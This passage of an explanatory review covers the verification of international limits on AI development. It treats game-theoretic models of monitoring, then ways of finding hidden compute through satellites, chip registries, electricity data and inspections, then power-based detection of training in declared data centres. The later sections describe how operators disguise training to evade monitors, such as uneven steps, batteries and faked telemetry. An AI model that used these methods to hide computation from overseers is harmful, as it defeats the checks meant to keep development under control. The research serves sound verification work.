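The first condition is the transparency requirement again, with the better detection probability. S and V now depend on how the watcher would punish a rival that is already open to its inspectors. The second condition is the security requirement. Wₒ is what a conflict would be worth to the watcher while the arming state was open, and Vc is what the arming state would get with no deal. The left side adds the current period, the watcher's payoff from turning on an open rival, and the arming state's payoff from expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the sum exceeds the total available, no division of that total can keep both states in the deal.

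Under the second condition, openness may improve the watcher's prospects by at most S + k/δ − λ(W − Vc), where S is the surplus from the earlier example. This limit is about 0.61 for a prize of 5 and about 0.11 for a prize of 10. A bigger prize therefore raises the detection the watcher needs and lowers the exposure the arming state can risk.

Suppose satellites and spies alone detect cheating with a probability of 0.1, the prize is 5, and each further 0.1 of detection improves the watcher's prospects in a conflict by 0.1, at the arming state's expense. Any level of openness that gives a detection probability between 0.36 and 0.71 then satisfies both states. The lower figure is above 0.33 because a watcher with better prospects wants a larger share, which leaves less to reward compliance. If each further 0.1 of detection improves the watcher's prospects by 0.3 instead, the watcher needs a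 probability of at least 0.44, but the arming state can safely allow no more than 0.30. No level of openness satisfies both, so the two states race although both would prefer not to.

The boundary between these cases is an advantage of about 0.2 for each 0.1 of detection. For a prize of 10, the boundary is about 0.013, so almost any leak would prevent a deal.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off. A third party could monitor the state and report only whether it was complying, much as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would. Each side would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated the third party. Better sensors could make national technical means sufficient. Open societies could monitor each other more easily because much of the information is already public.

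The model leaves out the option of banning a harmless activity to make violations easier to see. Coe and Vaynman's example is a ban on making any motor vehicles, civilian or military, which would have made limits on interwar armies easier to check but badly damaged the civilian economy. A treaty that shut down data centres would likewise make violations easier to see but harm the civilian economy.

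### How severe the trade-off is for AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two constraints on arms control. Detection is hard when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike. Disclosure is dangerous when the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, because an inspector who looks at one use sees others. They coded 24 weapons technologies and found five cases in which both constraints were severe, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970. Attempts to limit these technologies nearly always failed. Civilian nuclear plants can look like military ones, but they are separate from a country's other secrets, and states have accepted intensive inspection of them.

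Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the group where both constraints are severe, which they call the "dead zone". This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies. They suggest rules that limit what a state does with its AI systems instead of what those systems can do. Such rules need less inspection, but other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts this pessimism for AI in general but not for superintelligence. It argues that work on superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI development, and that the economy would not depend on a system nobody had built yet. A government could also protect its secrets by keeping large training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI.

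The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. A ban would leave superintelligence out of ordinary economic life, but Daley points out that the chips that could train it also serve customers and permitted research. Whether an inspector could tell forbidden training from ordinary training depends on the rule and the tools. Separating the clusters might reduce exposure, but the other side would want to verify the separation.

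### A pause on a clock

The quantities in Coe and Vaynman's model stay fixed from one period to the next. Gan starts from the observation that in AI they would change. In the pause he models, the leading country and the follower both stop capability research and continue safety research. The gap between their best models stays the same, but the total computing power in each country doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles every year, because research speeds up less than in proportion to compute.

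The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. Closing the last of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which is why the follower would need 12 months to catch up even though it is only six months behind.

A simplified version of the model gives the catch-up time as ln(1 + u)/g months, where g is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, u is about 3.9 and g is about 0.13. After two years of compliance, the follower's own research would be four times as fast, so u would be about 1 and the catch-up time about five months, close to the 5.74 months in the full model.

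In this model, the response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. It opens when the cheating begins, so the monitor must detect the cheating before the window closes. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 of the pause, it catches up in 8.61 months. A monitor that promises to detect cheating within a year could report the violation after ten months and meet its deadline, but the follower would already have caught up.

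Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances alone and the other does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the average number of findings a month that it would produce if the other side were cheating. The solution has two parts:

1. Cheating has to be unattractive. A cheat gets 1.0 if the other side finds out within the window and 3.2 if not, while compliance pays 2.5. Detection therefore has to have a probability of at least 1 − 1.5/2.2, or about 0.32, within the window. For a window of w months, this requires an m of at least 0.383/w.
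2. The agreement has to be worth its price. Pausing together beats racing by 1.5, so neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056 months long, or 6.89 months with unrounded figures. Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it at month 18.9, and after that the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds the agreement's value to either side.

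| Case | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and verify it | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
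| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous, which raises the value of keeping to it, but it does not slow the follower's catch-up. The model stops applying at month 31.8, the date for cheaper monitoring, because the pause in the example lasts 36 months and from month 31.8 on a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart. This does not mean that cooperation fails at that date.

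Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start because the countries would need a window of 13.79 months and have only 12. In the last row, which matters for close rivals, a follower six months behind but with the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least begin an agreement.

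*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related prediction that deterrence through the threat of sabotage would slow AI for a while but not halt it permanently. Gan's model offers a way to calculate how long such a delay might last.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff period, the follower's six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which bases them on judgment. He chose the values that each country places on survival and strategic control without evidence, and he also chose the cost of monitoring himself. Doubling the length of the takeoff period moves the date of the agreement only from month 18.9 to 19.1, but doubling the cost of monitoring results in no agreement.

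Cooperation also depends on how dangerous the race is. The main example assumes a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race. Gan's own simulation of the scenario gives about 2 and 80 per cent. At those levels the leader would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, in which racing carries a 28 per cent risk, the countries gain less from a pause and cooperation barely lasts beyond the first few days.

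The model also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader. The leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it would restart on schedule and progress faster. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. Gan's window is therefore relevant if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

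*The Manhattan Trap* questions Gan's assumption that each country would most like to advance alone. It argues that a lone winner might lose control of its system or provoke a war, so each country would rather hold back as long as the other did. In its example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. A government with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same, and a fairly weak check could give it that much confidence. With Gan's payoffs, a government that is confident the other will hold back has more reason to cheat, unless it fears detection. How much checking an agreement needs therefore depends on what governments believe about winning, and inspectors cannot observe those beliefs.

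### Combining the models

Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but, as Gan states, leaves out the security risk it creates. Coe and Vaynman include that risk but treat the expense of monitoring as negligible, and their model does not allow for cheating becoming easier over time. Both models assume that monitors never raise a false alarm, although Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the nature of their results.

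A rough way to make Coe and Vaynman's model change over time is to let λ, the chance that a period of cheating succeeds, rise as chips accumulate. The other values below come from the earlier example with a prize of 5.

| Chance that one period of cheating succeeds | Detection probability needed | Largest improvement in the watcher's prospects that openness may bring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
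| 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

As cheating becomes easier, the watcher needs to see more and the arming state can safely show less. Above a λ of about 0.22, even certain detection is not enough. If λ doubled every year, as research capacity does in Gan's model, it would pass that threshold after about 14 months.

Gan's model can account for exposure by treating what inspectors learn as an extra cost of monitoring. If exposure adds 50% to each government's inspection costs, the critical window rises from 6.89 to about 10.3 months, and cooperation ends just before month six. If it adds more than about 75%, the agreement cannot start. This calculation is crude because it ignores that one government's loss is partly the other's gain. It also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's worry that a government might use what it learned to attack.

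### Consequences for weak designs

A weak check can be enough to deter cheating. Gan's example requires a 0.32 chance of detection over the whole window, not each month, which is close to the 30 per cent that might deter a cheat according to the SIPRI chapter. But a cheat who ignored the odds would still succeed about two times in three. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would accept, a government would need a window of about 41 months to detect 90 per cent of breakouts in time, and it has 12 at best. An agreement could therefore be rational for both governments to keep and still give far less assurance than a legislature might demand.

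The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start would also have to increase over time. If the parties left it unchanged, its chance of catching a cheat in time would fall from 0.32 to about 0.24 after one year and 0.17 after two, and cheating would become worthwhile almost from the beginning. Negotiators who choose this minimum would need to write later increases into the agreement, or they would have to renegotiate just as each side had more to gain by cheating. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier restart date.

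Growth of this kind conflicts with the security requirement because stronger checks usually reveal more. Cheaper and less revealing technology could ease this conflict if it arrived in time. In Gan's example, the highest monitoring cost an agreement can bear, counting exposure as well as money, falls from 47 at the start to about 22 after two years. Monitoring costs would have to fall by roughly half every two years for the agreement to survive. This gives some support both to people who want to build verification tools before a treaty and to people who warn that waiting makes a treaty harder.

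The parties can also lower the demands on verification. A higher limit reduces the gain from cheating, fewer undeclared chips make cheating less likely to succeed, and a plan for restarting quickly leaves more of the window for detection. The window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a cap on new chips would slow the shrinking, but it would also restrict every civilian use of those chips. Gan does not model a cap and takes the growth of computing power as given.

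Most of the quantities in either model depend on how governments value control, survival and secrecy, so researchers can't measure them directly. But they can test how likely a monitor is to find a hidden facility of a given size, and how long the search would take.

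## Studies of how well hidden computing can be found from outside

The chance of finding a hidden AI facility depends mostly on its size. The public evidence comes from researchers who use satellite images, company records and electricity data. Their results could understate the chance of detection, because intelligence agencies can probably find more, or overstate it, because the researchers have mostly studied sites whose owners were not hiding them.

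*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, splits the control of AI chips into three tasks. Monitors must stop chips in supervised facilities from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips enter such facilities, and find any existing chips outside them. As the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips is the first of these tasks to fail.

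Monitors at a supervised facility know where every chip is and can cut the power as a last resort. The supply of new chips also depends on a handful of companies: TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Supervision and control of the chip supply remain largely effective when the forbidden cluster is small. Searching for the cluster gets harder, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more buildings of that size to rule out.

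If the number of chips needed for the same work falls threefold each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Tracking all new chips would at least limit the monitors' job, because they would have to find the existing stock only once, when the agreement began.

### What public sources have located

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has tried to map the world's AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch located facilities holding 15 per cent of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered only 13 large American sites. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100.

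The team has since studied many more sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the map covered 44 per cent of global AI computing at 86 sites in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46 per cent on 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The early figure was low because the team had studied few sites, so it is weak evidence of how many sites an outsider could find.

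Researchers seldom start with satellite images when they look for data centres. In one case, the *New York Times* reported Amazon data centres in Mississippi, and researchers who knew only the county scanned images of it, found freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the cooling units, and use that figure to estimate how many chips it holds. About 80 per cent of their power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An owner who declared 80,000 chips at a site that held 100,000 would be within that margin.

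Satellite images can expose a false declaration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and finds inconsistencies at both. A building's purpose is harder to see. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared images may show that a data centre is running, because a running data centre's temperature stays nearly constant through the day.

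Public coverage of data centres is thinnest in China, where a treaty would need it most. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation that uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Outsiders can study a Chinese site once they know about it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW), using satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of which chips were available. Huawei had not hidden this site, though, and a secret one would come with no company disclosures.

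### How the signs fade with size

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the outward signs of facilities of different sizes. Its counts of similar sites come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which probably missed many Chinese and company-owned data centres and predates much recent construction.

| Facility | Constant power use | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide at or above this size |
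|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

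The largest of the three facilities needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is a strong clue. A facility a tenth of the size would not give this clue. In the United States alone, millions of businesses each have an electricity load similar to that of a facility a hundredth of the size.

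A classifier for recognising data centres, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025, also failed on small facilities. It identified every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range recognition starts to fail. The test also used known sites, whereas a search of a whole country would have to distinguish data centres from every ordinary building that looks similar.

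### Counting chips and checking where they are

A chip registry like the one in MIRI's draft lets monitors subtract the chips owners have declared from the chips factories have shipped. The difference is the maximum number of chips that could be hidden.

Public data allow a rough version of this subtraction. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unexplained, so the largest possible hidden cluster would have roughly a million chips. That ceiling is high, because at the speed MIRI assumes, a million H100s working together would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 17 minutes.

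Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and this concentration makes most of it easy to trace. The rest is harder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them, and it leaves out smuggled chips. A treaty's registry would have better records, but it would need to be very accurate. If it missed 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips, the 202,000 unregistered chips could fill 20 sites of the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

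Other records can fill some gaps. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring customs data for AI chip imports that far exceed what a country's declared sites need, and payments for large purchases of AI hardware. The US State Department already checks how foreign buyers use American defence exports, through a programme called Blue Lantern. Baker and colleagues also suggest using documents from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, which could reveal a building that the chip records missed.

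Location checks keep a registry accurate after the first count. Inspectors can visit a site and count the chips, which Scher and Thiergart say governments could start doing immediately, but this needs access to the building. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location remotely. In a common design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. That may be enough to show that the chip is still in the expected region, but it will not identify the building.

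The remote check adds a warning when a registered chip moves too far or stops responding. It cannot find chips that were never registered or that lack the feature. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that current chips resist tampering well enough for their responses to be trusted. Governments already disagree about whether chips should have such a feature.

### How many places inspectors would have to visit

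Satellites, registries and customs records usually produce suspicions, and somebody then has to look inside a building. If inspectors choose their visits at random from a list, simple arithmetic gives the chance of success. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses this approximation:

chance of finding at least one covert site ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^S

Here N is the number of candidate places, S is the number that hold covert sites, and k is the number of visits, with no place visited twice. Each covert site goes unvisited with probability 1 − k/N, and the cheater succeeds only if none of them is visited.

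Suppose a country has 1,000 candidate buildings and 10 of them hold undeclared chips. Inspectors would need to visit 258 buildings at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. At five visits a week, that takes about a year. They would find two or three on average, but one is enough to prove a violation.

Anything that shortens the list cuts the number of visits almost in proportion, as long as the covert sites stay on it.

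| Candidates on the list | Covert sites on the list | Visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 200 | 10 | 51 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 200 | 5 | 90 |
| 200 | 1 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |

If power data rule out 800 of the 1,000 buildings without excluding any covert site, inspectors need 51 visits. If the data wrongly rule out half of the covert sites, inspectors need 90, still far fewer than the 258 needed without the data. If the data rule out all ten covert sites, visits to the remaining 200 buildings will find none. Inspectors therefore have a reason to visit some of the buildings that the data ruled out.

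Tips can narrow a list of suspected sites more than sensors can, because an informant may name a single building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. The rewards would be modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would combine tips with intelligence work and short-notice inspections.

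Short lists matter because governments have rarely offered many inspections. In 1963 the United States wanted seven a year for a nuclear test ban. Seven random visits among the 1,000 buildings would have only about a 7 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten covert sites. For a 95 per cent chance, the list could contain no more than 31 buildings.

A government that only wants to deter cheating needs fewer visits. In Parshall's account, a rational cheat goes ahead if the probability of being caught is below gain/(gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough, which takes 67 visits to the 1,000 buildings. If the expected gain is four times the penalty, the probability has to reach 80 per cent.

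All these numbers hold only if every visit to the right building succeeds. If half succeed, the number of visits rises from 258 to about 518. Nobody has measured how often inspectors would recognise undeclared AI chips.

### Searching through the electricity grid

Parshall applies the arithmetic to the whole United States, using electricity data to draw up the list. Developers can now spread a training run over many small clusters that exchange results occasionally, so Parshall starts from the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, 16 H100s. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts (kW) day and night, as much as 20 American households, and would stand out on a home's meter.

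A cluster with its own business meter is also fairly easy to find. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half of their peak, while a cluster's average stays close to its peak. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a similarly steady load in a typical month. At that rate, inspectors would have about 3,700 such buildings to follow up nationwide, while a national model of commercial buildings suggests about eight. However, a 16-chip cluster draws only half as much power as the smallest of these buildings, so the number of buildings with a similar load at that size is less certain.

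Utilities already do something like this. Sacramento's utility picked out customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, a seventh of what the cluster would use, and gave lists of them to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded. Growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. It credits its whole smart-meter programme, to which the network comparison was a late addition.

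Grid data cannot directly reveal a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip cluster, and inspectors would choose sites from this list at random to visit. The table gives the number of visits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, when inspectors do not know how big the clusters are.

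| Size of the covert training run | Visits a year |
|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 40,000 |
| 10^26 operations | About 6,700 |
| 10^27 operations | About 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more or bigger sites. The method weakens quickly below these sizes. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would need only one or two 16-chip clusters. With so few sites to find, catching it would take roughly 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year by the same arithmetic. For comparison, the American workplace-safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

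Parshall chose two years as the longest a run would last because, under a treaty that slowed progress, a longer run would be overtaken by one started later with better hardware and methods. At today's pace, the limit would be about 4.5 months. Inspectors would not need many more visits a year to find a large run, because a developer with less time would have to use more sites at once, making each visit more likely to find one. But inspectors would have to be ready from the first day.

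False alarms are a harder problem for detectors further up the network, on the lines that leave substations. These could detect a cluster switching on, or the rhythmic changes in power use that training causes. One false alarm a day on each of 200,000 lines would add up to six million a month, according to the study's appendices, which Parshall says an AI model wrote. A national search would need a false-alarm rate millions of times lower, and the tests so far cannot show that any detector achieves it. The average load on customers' meters is a cruder but more practical signal.

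The study also assumes that the inspectors trust the data and that the chips draw on the public grid. Both assumptions are reasonable when a government searches its own territory for a company that is breaking the law, but weak when it checks a rival, because the rival's utilities hold the records. Handing over those records would also reveal when hundreds of thousands of businesses are working and how hard, which is a lot to disclose to show that a few clusters do not exist. Such data can cause disputes even within one country, as when Sacramento's lists led to a lawsuit.

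### Assurance by size of site

Outside monitoring works best against the largest sites, and monitors have time to find them during construction. In Epoch's 2025 data, companies took between one and 3.6 years from starting construction to reach a gigawatt, enough to supply about a million American homes. Free satellite images show the land being cleared at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000. They warn that little research exists on how well a determined owner could hide a site.

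| Undeclared site | Chance of detection | Time to detection | What the check reveals besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large: 100,000 H100-equivalents or more | High, although public information does not support a figure | Often during construction | Little that foreign intelligence could not already collect |
| Medium: about 10,000 | High if the owner is not hiding it, unknown if the owner is | Depends on how often monitors re-examine likely buildings; no published test has timed this | Little from satellites; the owner's purchases and chip locations if monitors also use a registry |
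| Small: 1,000 or fewer | Very low for satellites alone; 95 per cent for some large runs spread over many sites, with trusted grid data and thousands of visits a year | Up to two years | Electricity use at hundreds of thousands of businesses, and the inside of every building visited |

Some useful work needs even less hardware than the smallest cluster in Parshall's study. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to produce about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes their work easier to detect.

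## Experiments on monitoring declared data centres

Monitors of a declared data centre know where its chips are but not what they are doing. Reading the code, data and model weights would show this but also reveal most of what a company or government wants to protect. Researchers are testing two less revealing approaches. One infers the type of work from the chips' power use. The other takes fingerprints of the data centre's traffic and later reruns a random sample of the work in a sealed computer. Neither can find an undeclared site, and nearly all the results so far come from simulations, single chips or small test systems.

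### Finding training in a power meter

During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then draw about 30 per cent less power while they exchange results. They repeat this cycle roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at random and the software regroups them at every step.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a monitor could recognise this beat with a meter on a site's power supply. The monitor owns the meter, while the operator controls everything behind it and knows how the detection works. Because companies keep facility-scale measurements private, the team simulated the readings. Each simulated site declared that it was running inference. One large job, either inference or training, took 90 per cent of the AI load,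 and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs took the rest. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.)

One slow chip holds up all the others, so heat, faulty parts and network congestion keep changing the beat. When it drifted by 0.1 hertz (cycles per second), a standard test for a fixed frequency caught 59 per cent of runs, down from 98. The team therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a moving signal:

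1. Split five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds.
2. In each slice, measure how strongly each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz stands out from the rest.
3. Find the path through the slices that follows the strongest signal, with a penalty for every jump in frequency.
4. Suspect training if the path's average score exceeds a threshold.

The team set the threshold so that 1 per cent of simulated honest sites would exceed it. When the operator did not try to hide its runs, five minutes of readings were enough to catch 96 to 100 per cent of them, depending on how far the beat drifted. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the method caught only a third of runs.

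### What it costs to hide the beat

The team then tested eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of these settings, the method still detected at least 95 per cent of runs within five minutes. It detected every run even when training made up only a fifth of the site's AI load. Adding random idle time between steps hid at most 24 per cent of runs, and training took about 2.6 times as long at the setting that hid the most.

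The disguise that worked was making the training steps very uneven. A developer normally processes a fixed number of small batches of data, eight in this test, before each update of the model's weights. If the number varies enough, the updates come at irregular times and the beat fades. A "long-step" version, which raised the average to 25 batches, hid 55 per cent of five-minute windows, and a "mixed-step" version, which kept the average at eight, hid 73 per cent.

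Neither version slows the chips, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. The team measured this by training a small, 30-million-parameter language model on one chip. Long-step training needed 267 per cent more computation than honest training to reach the same quality. Mixed-step training needed 93 per cent more, or 81 per cent more after the team tuned the training settings for it.

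A real training run lasts far longer than five minutes, which provides more evidence but also more chances for error. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per five-minute window, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. The team therefore combined the evidence from all the windows. For each window, it calculated p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and converted this into a factor of 1/(2√p). A score that one training-free window in 100 would match or exceed gives a factor of 5, and a typical score gives about 0.7. The monitor multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, this happened three times, in line with the intended rate of 0.1 per cent.

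| Disguise | Extra computation needed | Runs caught, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run |
|---|---|---|
| Long-step | 267% | 68% within one hour, 95% within three, all within six |
| Mixed-step | 93% | 44% within one hour, 75% within six, 87% within a day |

Twelve windows caught 44 per cent of mixed-step runs within an hour. They would have caught 98 per cent if each window had an independent 27 per cent chance of exposing a run. The actual rate was lower partly because the combined test is stricter and partly because some runs are much harder to catch than others. The method caught mixed-step runs with a beat between about 0.9 and 1.3 hertz in 1 to 7 per cent of windows. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up at all, so watching for longer would not have helped.

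The 87 per cent figure is an average over beats that the team drew at random between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz, but an operator who knew the method could choose beats in the hard range. That range holds about 40 per cent of the beats. If all the runs that escaped detection were in it, about a third of the runs there escaped, so such an operator would face a roughly two in three chance of being caught within a day. This is still well above the 0.32 needed for deterrence in Gan's example.

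A regular beat in power use can come from sources other than training. Kimpson and colleagues found that one chip's own power management produced a signal between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz, and they expect that some inference, such as bulk processing of stored requests, could also look like training. A monitor could keep a list of the known beats from these other sources at each site, but compiling it requires access to the hardware, and an operator who knew the list could run its training at one of those frequencies. An operator could also hide the beat with a large battery, which would smooth the site's power draw without slowing the work. The monitor could detect this by metering the battery, which would have to charge and discharge at the same beat.

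Agreements that allow some training are harder to monitor, because the meter would also detect permitted runs and could not easily measure their size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that total energy use sets only a loose limit on how much computation took place. The energy needed for a given amount of computation varies, so hidden work can fit within the margin of error. A monitor can narrow the margin by rerunning some of the declared work and measuring the energy it uses.

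### Measuring each chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip was training or running one of 17 open models, doing work unrelated to AI, or idle. A classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. It recognised training mainly by the weight updates, which have a distinctive electrical pattern because the chip spends them waiting for memory.

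Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of training samples under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the other, in which the operator trains a small add-on to the model in short bursts between stretches of inference. A rule that detects the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule for this disguise, so the result does not predict how well they would detect a new one. Every training sample also contained a complete update, and an operator who updated less often could leave some five-second windows without one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a related case, using recordings of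 training episodes hidden inside declared inference.

Chips also report their own power, temperature and activity, and using these readings would avoid the need for a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to identify training. Their classifier averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across 20 families of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest. Because the operator's own software collects the readings, a cheating operator could invent them or replay a recording of permitted work. A probe that belongs to the monitor would solve this problem, but a better classifier would not.

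These experiments have improved the prospects for power monitoring. Scher and Thiergart had thought it would probably be difficult to classify work from power readings if the operator was trying to deceive the monitor. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues now report false-alarm rates, but only for simulated sites.

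### Capturing traffic and rerunning a sample

Power readings can suggest that a site is training a model, but they cannot show which model it is running. That takes a record of the work itself. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, describes a system for producing one in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the data that enters and leaves the computers.
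2. The taps turn each piece of data into a hash, a short string that changes if the data changes but does not reveal it. The monitor receives only the hashes.
3. The host stores the original data, which never leaves the site.
4. The monitor later picks some hashes at random and asks the host to account for them.
5. The host loads the matching data into a sealed computer on the site, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the work.
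6. The sealed computer tells the monitor whether the work followed the rules, in a form that both sides agreed beforehand.

The host commits to its records before it knows which ones the monitor will choose, so it cannot prepare innocent-looking versions of only those records.

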